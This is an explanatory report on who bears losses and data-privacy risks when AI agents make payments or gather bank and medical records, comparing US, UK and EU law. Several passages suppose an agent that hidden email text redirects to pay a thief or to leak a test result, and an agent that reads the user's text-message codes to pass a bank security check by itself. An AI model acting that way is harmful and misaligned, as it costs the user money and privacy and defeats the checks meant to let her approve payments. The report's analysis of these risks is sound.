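In June 2024 the consumer bureau warned companies that including an unenforceable term in a consumer contract could be deceptive, because customers may believe the term and give up their rights. The bureau withdrew that warning in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The underlying law remains, but banks now have less reason to expect the bureau to enforce it.

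Democrats in Congress proposed a broader fix for payment scams in 2024. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, supported by the National Consumer Law Center, would have extended the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that consumers make because of fraud. It would also have removed the exclusion for wire transfers and divided losses between the sending and receiving banks. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

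A law along those lines would help Maria in the case of the thief's hidden text, because she would no longer have to prove that someone else started the payment. It wouldn't help when an agent sends $1,200 through its own error. To cover that, lawmakers or the bureau would have to make the agent's company responsible. The simplest way would be to confirm that a company whose software makes payments for consumers is a financial institution under Regulation E. This would put the loss on the business best able to prevent it, but people who run free agents on their own computers might have no company to recover the money from.

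## How do the UK and the EU divide the same loss?

In the UK and the EU, a bank must refund any payment the customer didn't consent to, usually by the end of the next business day. Maria is better protected there than in the United States if the company behind her agent is licensed to start payments, but she may be worse off if she gave her bank password to an unlicensed company.

### When a payment counts as authorized

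The EU's rules come from the second Payment Services Directive, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), which EUR-Lex lists as still in force. The UK's version, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, is nearly identical. Under both, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form she agreed with her bank. Any other payment is unauthorized, even if the payer benefited from it.

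These rules don't settle what happens when an agent makes a mistake. If Maria asks for a £120 payment and the agent sends £1,200, she can argue that she never consented to £1,200. The bank can reply that the agreed form of consent is a login and an approval, and that it received both. Banks write the terms that set this form, so they have some room to define consent in their favour.

The bank's argument has a weakness, because a thief with the right codes could pass the same test. Under the directive, a record that someone used the customer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove that she authorized the payment. If she denies authorizing it, the bank has to prove at least that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault.

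### How much the customer can lose

A customer must report an unauthorized payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank must then refund it by the end of the next business day unless it suspects fraud and tells the authorities why. That is much faster than American law requires.

When a thief uses stolen credentials, a bank in the EU may make the customer pay the first €50 of the loss. The UK limit is £35, according to *Payer or payee's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*. The customer pays nothing if she couldn't have detected the theft before the payment, and nothing for payments made after she tells the bank.

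Unlike American law, the European rules penalize serious carelessness. A customer bears the whole loss if she caused it by breaking her duties deliberately or through gross negligence, and those duties include taking all reasonable steps to keep her login details safe. Giving a password to an unlicensed agent company looks like a deliberate breach. If criminals then stole the password from the company, a British or German bank could argue that Maria should bear the whole loss. In the United States, prompt reporting would limit her share to $50.

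The bank has to prove that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. It also can't charge her for the loss if it skipped a compulsory security check, unless she acted fraudulently.

Unlike Regulation E, the UK rules also protect very small businesses and charities. Banks can agree on weaker terms with larger companies.

### Why an agent has trouble with the security check

Freshfields (2026) explains that British and European payment firms must apply "strong customer authentication" when a user starts an electronic payment. The customer has to provide at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to the exact amount and payee. If Maria's agent uses her password, the payment goes like this:

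1. The agent logs in and fills in the payment form.
2. The bank sends Maria's phone a notification with the amount and the payee.
3. She approves the payment with her fingerprint, or refuses it.
4. If anyone changes the amount or the payee afterwards, her approval no longer works.

The agent can't supply the fingerprint, but if the bank texts a code instead, an agent that can read Maria's messages might pass the check by itself.

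Some lawyers see the check as an obstacle to useful agents. Pinsent Masons argues that the check was designed for payments started by people and works poorly for agents that make many payments. This objection is weaker for a single large payment, where the check gives Maria a chance to notice the extra zero.

Banks may skip the check in some cases. The EU's main exemptions for online transfers are:

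- payments to someone on the customer's list of trusted payees
- repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, after the first
- payments of up to €30, with a new check after five payments or €100 in total
- payments the bank rates as low-risk, up to a limit that depends on its fraud rate and never exceeds €500

Maria's electricity bill changes every month, so the second exemption wouldn't help her agent, but the first would if she had put the company on her list. The bank chooses whether to use an exemption, and it has little reason to use one for agents, because skipping the check makes it harder to pass a loss on to the customer.

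Variable recurring payments avoid repeated checks because Maria approves the payee and limits once. In the UK, customers have mostly used them to move money between their own accounts, but an industry scheme for other uses began in 2026. The government plans to give licensed providers a legal right to set up these payments.

A direct debit is even simpler, because the electricity company collects the money, so no agent has to send it. In the EU, a customer can reclaim a euro direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason.

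### When a licensed company starts the payment

A payment initiation provider is a licensed company that starts payments from a customer's account at another bank without ever holding the money. It may not change the amount or payee the customer gave it. If Maria's agent company has this licence and a payment goes wrong, the loss moves in stages:

1. Maria reports the payment to her bank.
2. The bank refunds her by the end of the next business day, even if the provider caused the problem.
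3. The bank asks the provider to repay it.
4. The provider has to prove that its part of the process worked properly. If it was at fault, it must compensate the bank immediately.

Maria doesn't have to work out whose software failed or obtain the agent's log. The company that has the log needs it to defend itself. Providers must also carry insurance or a similar guarantee, so they are a safer source of compensation than a company whose terms limit its liability to $100.

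Consent still matters. If Maria's phone showed £1,200 and she approved it, the payment was probably authorized, however the mistake began.

### Does an agent's company need that licence?

It depends on how the agent pays:

| What the agent does | Does its company need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Starts payments from customers' bank accounts | Almost certainly |
| Prepares a payment that a licensed firm, such as TrueLayer, starts | Probably not, if the customer gives her consent to the licensed firm |
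| Reads accounts directly and summarizes spending | Yes, though the requirements are lighter |
| Enters the customer's saved card details at a shop's checkout | Unsettled |
| Runs on the customer's own computer, with no company operating it | No, because nobody is providing a service |

Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports the regulator's view that a business can't avoid the need for authorization by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA said it would use its powers against unlicensed services if necessary, and it expects some products to need a licence only once they gain new abilities.

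A licence may not suit every agent. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the people responsible for a licensed firm's payments need appropriate control over its systems, which is difficult when the system makes its own choices. The law firm still considers the UK well placed for agent payments because licensed providers already start payments with customers' explicit consent.

### The electricity bill again

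The table applies British and EU rules to the five American cases, with the bill now £120.

| What happens | Likely result in the UK and the EU | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the electricity company £1,200 | If Maria approved that amount on her phone, she has to ask the company for the extra £1,080. If a licensed provider sent it without her approval of the amount, the bank probably refunds her. | Better with a licensed provider, otherwise the same |
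| Hidden text in an email makes the agent send £120 to a thief | If Maria approved the payment, a British bank probably refunds between £20 and £120, and an EU bank probably refunds nothing. If she never saw it, the result is unsettled. | Better in the UK if she approved it |
| A thief steals the agent's payment token and sends himself money | The bank refunds everything by the next business day and recovers it from the licensed provider that lost the token | Faster, and she doesn't owe the first $50 |
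| The agent pays after Maria has told the bank to cut it off | The bank refunds the payment, even if it paid her own bill | Better, because benefiting doesn't make a payment authorized |
| The agent charges £1,200 to her credit card | She probably has to ask the electricity company for a refund | The same, though the card issuer is more likely to ask her to approve the amount first |

In the fourth result, a court could well stop Maria from keeping both the refund and a paid bill. She can also prove more easily that she told the bank, because a UK bank must give her the means to prove it for 18 months if she asks, while Wells Fargo's American terms require customers to keep their own proof.

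In the UK, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 covers the last case. A cardholder isn't liable when her card is used by someone who is neither acting as her agent nor treated by law as her agent. An assistant she gave her card number to would probably count as acting as her agent.

Card networks may offer more protection than the law requires. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes American Express's protection for purchases made by agents, launched in April 2026, as the first from a card scheme.

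### Why Britain's scam refunds may not cover a deceived agent

A customer who sends money to a scammer has authorized the payment, so the ordinary refund rules don't help her. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), where a couple had sent £700,000 to fraudsters, the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally must carry out its customer's clear instruction, even if a scammer has deceived her.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many of these payments anyway. The scheme covers bank transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank normally pays within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100, so Maria might recover only £20 of her £120. It may also refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable.

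A payment qualifies only if a fraudster manipulated, deceived or persuaded *a consumer* into transferring the money. If hidden text deceives Maria's agent and the agent pays without her seeing the details, her bank can argue that nobody deceived her, and that she authorized the payment by giving the agent standing permission to pay. If the bank wins both arguments, she gets nothing under either set of rules.

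She can reply that she meant to pay her electricity company and the money went to a thief, which is the loss the scheme exists to cover. She can also reply that if the fraud didn't affect her own decision, as the bank may insist, it is hard to see how she consented to pay the thief. The bank shouldn't be able to treat the agent's decision as hers when judging whether she consented but not when judging whether she was deceived.

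Maria's position is stronger if the agent fills in the thief's account number and she taps "approve" herself, because the fraudster has then deceived a consumer. But if the bank warned her that the name didn't match the account and she ignored the warning, the bank could argue that she was grossly negligent.

The scheme's rules could be widened to cover a deceived agent without a new Act, because the 2023 law behind them covers payments that follow fraud or dishonesty. The Payment Systems Regulator wrote the scheme's narrower definition. *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026) sets out the government's plan to abolish that regulator and move its work to the FCA, so the FCA may end up deciding whether to widen the definition.

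### What the new EU regulation would change

The EU is replacing its 2015 directive with a new directive on licensing and a regulation that will apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced the negotiators' agreement in November 2025. Member states' governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament still has to hold its second vote, and the chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged.

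Ecovis expects the regulation to apply about 21 months after publication (*RegRally Insights*, 2026). If the EU publishes it early in 2027, banks will have to follow it from late 2028.

Under the best-known change, banks will have to reimburse customers who are defrauded by criminals pretending to work for their bank, Linklaters reports. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal covered consumers manipulated by a fraudster using the bank's name, email address or phone number, and required them to report the fraud promptly to the police and the bank. This rule wouldn't help Maria with the fake bill, because the thief posed as an electricity company. Even hidden text that claimed to come from her bank would raise the same question as in the UK, whether the thief had manipulated her or only her software.

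A broader duty may help her more. Ecovis reports that banks will also be liable for scam payments if they failed to take adequate measures to prevent fraud. Before sending any transfer, they will have to check that the payee's name matches the account, and they will be liable for misdirected payments if they don't offer this check. If hidden text changed only the account number, the check should reveal the mismatch. The protection would depend on who received the warning, since an agent under a thief's influence might click past it.

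Linklaters also reports that banks will have to offer spending limits, which would cap losses from an agent's mistakes as well as from theft. None of these changes was written specifically for AI agents. Companies that supply supporting technology for payments would become liable, up to the value of each affected payment, if they failed to support the security check. That liability wouldn't cover an agent that completed the check but paid the wrong person.

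### What UK regulators said in 2026

British regulators began the year applying existing law to agents and ended it considering new rules. In its March *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FCA promised to consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments". Payment Expert (2026) called this the FCA's most concrete commitment on the subject so far.

In July the government asked whether it should update the rules on authentication, consent and liability for agents' payments. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that, in a separate plan, the government identified uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a barrier to adopting AI in finance. Also in July, FCA executive director Sheldon Mills predicted in a review for the regulator that agents would change how people use financial services, Pinsent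 Masons reports.

By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Later that month, the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). In November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies launching these agents.

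The FCA's November guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), leaves much of the immediate decision to banks and payment firms. Albu reports that they should work out how to recognize an agent, what it may do and what the customer has agreed to. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities would follow. A British bank can therefore be cautious, but it must still admit licensed providers.

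The government could remove much of the remaining doubt with a rule that a payment is unauthorized if an agent pays more than the customer asked, or pays someone else, without her approving the details herself. Banks would then refund her and recover the money from the licensed provider. Banks would still need protection against customers who change their minds about a purchase and blame the agent, so the rule would work best if providers had to keep a record of each instruction.

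## Who answers for the data once the agent has it?

The company that runs the agent is responsible for the copy it holds, but mainly under its own privacy terms and general consumer-protection law. The stricter rules that bind the bank or hospital usually don't apply to that copy. Regulation E sets out when a bank has to refund money stolen from an account, but no equivalent rule compensates someone whose medical or spending history leaks.

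Suppose Maria is having fertility treatment. Her bank account shows a $180 payment to the clinic, and her hospital record contains a hormone test. A stranger could learn about the treatment from either record, but American law treats the two differently.

### Following the payment out of the bank

Maria connects her bank account to ChatGPT through Plaid, then asks ChatGPT to email a summary of her spending to her accountant.

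| Who now has the payment record | Main federal law | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Her bank | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Bank regulators, and the CFPB on privacy |
| Plaid | Probably the same Act, because Plaid processes financial data | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on security, and the CFPB on privacy |
| OpenAI | The FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and possibly Gramm-Leach-Bliley | The FTC, and possibly the CFPB |
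| The email service | The FTC Act | The FTC |

State attorneys general can also bring cases under their own consumer-protection laws. Maria can't sue anyone under either federal Act.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to explain how they share customers' information and to let customers opt out of some sharing. They also need a written security programme, which for companies such as Plaid includes encryption and checks on their suppliers. Because OpenAI received the data at Maria's request, it isn't the bank's supplier, and the bank has no duty under the Act to supervise what OpenAI does with the data.

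Whether OpenAI is a financial institution is unsettled. The Act covers companies "significantly engaged" in financial activities, which include processing financial data and giving financial advice. A budgeting app is clearly covered. OpenAI could argue that the Finances feature is a small part of a general assistant, and a regulator could reply that it tracks a user's bills, debts and investments much as a budgeting app does. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary or a registered investment adviser, but that disclaimer doesn't decide whether the Act applies.

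The Act also does little to ensure that Maria hears about a leak. The FTC's safeguards rule requires the companies it covers to report a breach to the FTC within 30 days if the breach exposes the unencrypted data of at least 500 customers, but it doesn't require them to tell the customers. State laws require companies to notify people about some breaches. Many of those laws cover Social Security numbers and account numbers but not a plain list of purchases, so Maria might never learn that a stranger had seen her payment to the clinic.

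### What the Section 1033 rule would have added

The 2024 rule would have put clearer limits on OpenAI and Plaid. According to CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights*, a company that wanted a customer's data through the rule would have had to promise to:

- collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer requested
- get the customer's permission again at least once a year, and otherwise stop collecting
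- stop using and keeping data it no longer needed for that service after the permission ended
- meet the Gramm-Leach-Bliley security standards, whether or not that Act covered it
- put the same main duties in its contract with any other company before passing the data on

The rule treats targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of data as separate from the service the customer requested. If Maria asked for a budget, the company couldn't use her clinic payment to advertise vitamins to her.

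Training an AI model on the data is a harder case. The rule lets a company use data when doing so is reasonably necessary to improve the service the customer requested. OpenAI could argue that training on budgeting conversations makes ChatGPT better at budgeting. It would have more trouble defending a decision to train a general model on those conversations, since that model also writes poems and computer code.

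The CFPB can't enforce these limits while the court order blocking the rule stands. A company may still follow them by choice or because a contract requires it.

### Following the test result out of the hospital

Suppose Maria uses Claude. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) describes how Claude gets medical records. Maria turns on a connector from HealthEx, a company that gathers medical records. She then verifies her identity and connects her patient portal logins, and HealthEx combines the records from her different providers. When she asks about her hormone test, Claude requests the relevant part of the record from HealthEx.

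| Who now has the test result | Main protection | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | HIPAA | The health department's Office for Civil Rights and state attorneys general |
| HealthEx, working for Maria | The FTC Act, the FTC's health breach rule and state health-privacy laws | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in some states, Maria |
| Anthropic | The same | The same |
| Another tool that Claude sends the result to | The FTC Act and its own terms, and perhaps the breach rule and state laws | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in some states, Maria |

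HHS's *Does a HIPAA covered entity bear liability* explains that HIPAA's protections end at the second row, once an app receives the record at the patient's direction, unless the app's company is a HIPAA-covered organisation or a "business associate" of one. An aggregator that collects records through TEFCA, the national exchange network, must follow many of HIPAA's rules under the network's contract, but Maria can't count on those terms to bind the AI company that receives the data next.

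The last row is the hardest to police. Anthropic warns on HealthEx's connector page that it doesn't control outside developers' tools and can't verify that they will work as intended. In the original version of its health feature, OpenAI told users that an outside app they turned on might receive relevant parts of a health conversation, along with their IP address and approximate location. Each new recipient has its own privacy terms, which few users will read before approving a request.

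### When does an agent's company work for the hospital?

Under HIPAA, a business associate is a company that handles patients' records on behalf of a hospital, doctor or insurer. It must sign a contract that limits what it does with the records, and the Office for Civil Rights can fine it directly. HIPAA applies to the company because of whom it works for, even if it never signs the contract.

Whether HIPAA covers ChatGPT's handling of patient records depends on whom OpenAI is working for. In September 2026, OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorized patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). OpenAI is ordinarily a hospital's business associate when ChatGPT processes records for the hospital in this way. But if Maria connects the same hospital to Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI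 works for her and HIPAA doesn't apply. OpenAI offers no business associate contract for that product.

The difference affects who may read the data. Maria has no contract like OpenAI's agreement for business customers that handle health records, which includes an option, with some limits, to keep their content out of the logs OpenAI uses for abuse monitoring and human review.

A hospital is responsible for an app provided on its behalf, but not for one the patient chose. Fader writes in *OCR Issues HIPAA FAQs on Software Apps* that a records vendor such as Epic can also be liable if it owns the app or has a business associate relationship with the app's developer. If a hospital offered patients Epic's own assistant in its portal, HIPAA would therefore probably protect the conversation, but it would not protect the same question typed into ChatGPT.

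### What the FTC's breach rule and state laws add

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many companies that HIPAA does not, including makers of health apps. After a breach of unsecured health information, a covered company must notify its customers, the FTC and sometimes the media. The rule probably covers an assistant that gathers records from several hospitals for the patient's own use.

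FTC amendments that took effect in July 2024 clarified that a breach includes unauthorized disclosures, not only hacking. If hidden text tricked Maria's agent into emailing her test result to a stranger, the company would probably have to tell her. The rule covers data reaching someone without permission, so it wouldn't normally apply if a company used her records internally for a new purpose.

The FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to *FTC Health Breach Notification Rule*, a guide from the compliance company Accountable. It has settled for much less than the maximum. Its first case under the rule was against GoodRx, a drug-discount service that it accused of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others. In 2023 GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, which was owed to the government and did not compensate users.

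State laws go further, but unevenly:

- Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, and separate consent to share it. A consumer can sue, but has to prove an injury to her business or property, and distress alone doesn't count.
- Nevada has a similar law, but consumers can't sue under it.
- California treats many apps that store medical information for patients like healthcare providers. A patient can claim $1,000 for a negligent release without proving a loss, though courts have required proof that someone actually viewed the record.

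Washington's health-privacy law exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. If OpenAI counted as a financial institution, the record of Maria's clinic payment could lose the Washington law's protection.

### What the assistants promise

Because there are so few specific rules, a company's own terms matter a great deal. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its promises, but the company chooses what to promise.

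| Assistant and date of terms | Training | After the user disconnects | Review of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT, November 2026 | Excludes synced records, but may include conversations about them, depending on the user's settings | OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days. Conversations stay until the user deletes them. | OpenAI may review content, and its safety and support vendors may have access |
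| Finances in ChatGPT, November 2026 | May include conversations, depending on the user's settings | OpenAI and Plaid delete data from the connection within 30 days. Conversations stay until the user deletes them. | No separate rule for finances |
| Claude, January to August 2026 | Excludes health data, according to the January launch announcement. May include other conversations if the user allows it. | Access ends, and users may have a legal right to request deletion | Anthropic may analyse conversations flagged for safety |
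| Copilot Health, March 2026 | None | Access ends immediately, and users can delete their data | Strict access controls, but no promise to rule out human review |

Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), sets out terms that apply only inside that product. If a patient uploads a PDF of the same test to the ordinary Copilot, different terms apply, and Microsoft can store the file for up to 18 months.

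Such promises may not last. In early November 2026, OpenAI still promised on its help page not to train its main models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. Its privacy notice of 19 November allows such training, depending on those settings, to "help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". Users who object have to turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone".

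OpenAI still excludes the synced records from training. That protects less than it seems to, because a conversation about a hormone test will usually repeat the result. Maria can delete the conversation later, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, had warned about this in January. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she said that ChatGPT was bound only by its own promises and "can change the terms of its service at any time". She overstated the first point, since the FTC's breach rule and state laws also bind OpenAI, but OpenAI did change its terms within a year.

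The FTC limits how a company can use a change like this. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the maker of Hooked on Phonics, for applying a looser privacy policy to information collected under a stricter one. OpenAI's notice doesn't distinguish between conversations before and after 19 November. If OpenAI trained on the older ones without asking users, the FTC could argue that the company had broken its earlier promise.

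Anthropic's terms also leave room for doubt. Anthropic said in January that it didn't use health data to train models, but its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* lets it use such data "in an aggregated form" to develop and improve its services. Its general rules, in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, current in August, allow training on consumers' chats if they agree, with no exception for conversations about health. Anthropic may also use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team.

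Users who allow training also agree to a longer retention period of five years, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic removes the user's ID from the chats before training and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. These steps help, but a detailed spending history can identify someone even without a name.

### Who pays after a breach?

The companies divide the cost among themselves by contract. A bank typically wants an indemnity from the aggregator, meaning a promise to cover the bank's losses if the aggregator causes a breach. The aggregator wants the same from its clients. The terms are mostly secret. The 2024 rule would have left the division of costs to contracts and existing law.

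Suppose thieves steal the data of 10,000 customers from a small agent company. The bank spends $15 per customer on letters, phone calls and new account numbers, or $150,000 in total. It bills the aggregator, which bills the agent company. If that company's contract caps its liability at $100,000, the aggregator or the bank has to pay the other $50,000. If the company goes bankrupt and has no insurance, they may have to pay the full $150,000.

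None of this money goes to the customers, who aren't parties to those contracts. To recover anything, Maria usually has to show that she suffered harm and that this breach caused it, and both are difficult. If a scammer phones her and mentions the clinic, he could have learned about it from the clinic, the bank, Plaid, OpenAI or her email. The agent company's logs might show which, but she would normally have to sue before she could demand them.

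A federal court may not hear the case if nobody has yet misused the data. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses recover damages, but not the other 6,332, because their false alerts had stayed in the bureau's files. By that reasoning, Maria would have a much better case if a stranger received her test result than if a company merely kept it too long.

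In the best-known case over connected bank data, customers accused Plaid of using login screens that looked like their banks' own and of collecting far more transaction data than their apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to a $58 million settlement, which a federal judge in California approved in 2022. The settlement also required Plaid to delete some data, collect less and keep its Plaid Portal available.

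The changes to Plaid's practices probably mattered more to most customers than the money. The settlement covered tens of millions of people, so an equal split would have given each person roughly a dollar or less. Only people who filed claims were paid, which made their shares larger.

### Why leaked data has no refund rule

Regulation E works because a bank can see how much money is missing and put it back. Once a secret is out, nobody can make it private again, and the harm depends on who learns it. Maria might not mind if her sister learned about the treatment but might be badly hurt if her employer did.

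No federal law gives people whose data has leaked anything like Regulation E's deadlines and burden of proof, even though those protections don't depend on putting a price on the loss. People can complain to a regulator, but any penalty it wins usually goes to the government. In 2009 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to find a way to share HIPAA penalties with the patients harmed. In 2022 the department was still asking the public for ideas on how to do it.

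The gap also gives companies weak incentives to protect data. A bank that lets thieves empty 10,000 accounts pays for the losses within weeks, while an agent company that leaks 10,000 spending histories may pay only for notices, a few months of credit monitoring and possibly a lawsuit years later.

### How could lawmakers close the gap?

The simplest change would be to apply the Section 1033 rule's security requirements and limits on data use and retention to any company that receives account data, including companies that run AI agents. These duties would apply regardless of how the dispute over banks' duty to share data is resolved. Congress would probably have to act, because the CFPB's authority over these companies is in dispute. A 2023 bill from Representative Patrick McHenry would have extended Gramm-Leach-Bliley to data aggregators, but it did not become law. For health data, Senator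 Bill Cassidy introduced a bill in November 2025 to create HIPAA-like protections for health apps and wearable devices.

Companies object that strict limits would block useful features, but an assistant could ask for separate consent to each new use, as India's rules require. A more serious problem is that copying HIPAA might disappoint patients, because HIPAA lets hospitals share records for treatment, payment and routine operations without asking them. A rule that let each company use data only for the service the user requested would suit agents better.

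Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued that companies holding sensitive personal data should owe their users a fiduciary duty of loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Such a duty would make it hard for OpenAI to justify training on Maria's medical conversations merely because she had overlooked a setting. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first proposed in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies.

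Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in a 2019 critique of Balkin's idea that a company can't be loyal to its users if it earns money in ways that conflict with their interests. Their argument applies well to an assistant that earns commissions on credit cards. In banking, it would be safer to impose the duty of loyalty once a company has the data than to make it a condition of access, which could shut out nearly every app.

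**Statutory damages** are sums set by law that a consumer can claim without proving a loss. The law on credit reports already provides them, at $100 to $1,000 per consumer when a company willfully breaks the rules. ChatGPT can show Maria her Experian credit report next to her bank transactions, but she has no federal right to a similar sum if someone mishandles the transactions. California allows $100 to $750 per person, adjusted for inflation, when poor security leads to the theft of certain data. For 10,000 people, that comes to between $1 million and $7.5 million.

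A company that faced that bill would have good reason to delete data it didn't need. But fixed sums can far exceed the harm. California's wiretapping law allows $5,000 per violation, and a jury found in 2025 that Meta had broken it by collecting data from Flo, a period-tracking app. At that rate, a class of one million people could claim $5 billion. Small developers might leave the market to avoid that risk, and large ones might settle weak claims. *TransUnion* would also keep some of these cases out of federal court, because people who suffered no concrete harm can't sue for damages there, even if Congress gives them a right to.

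A cap on the total would answer much of the objection. Lawmakers could also limit the payments to cases where data reached an outsider or a company used it in a way it had promised not to. They could require the company to produce its logs when a customer makes a credible complaint. That would help Maria more than a larger payment she could not prove she was owed.
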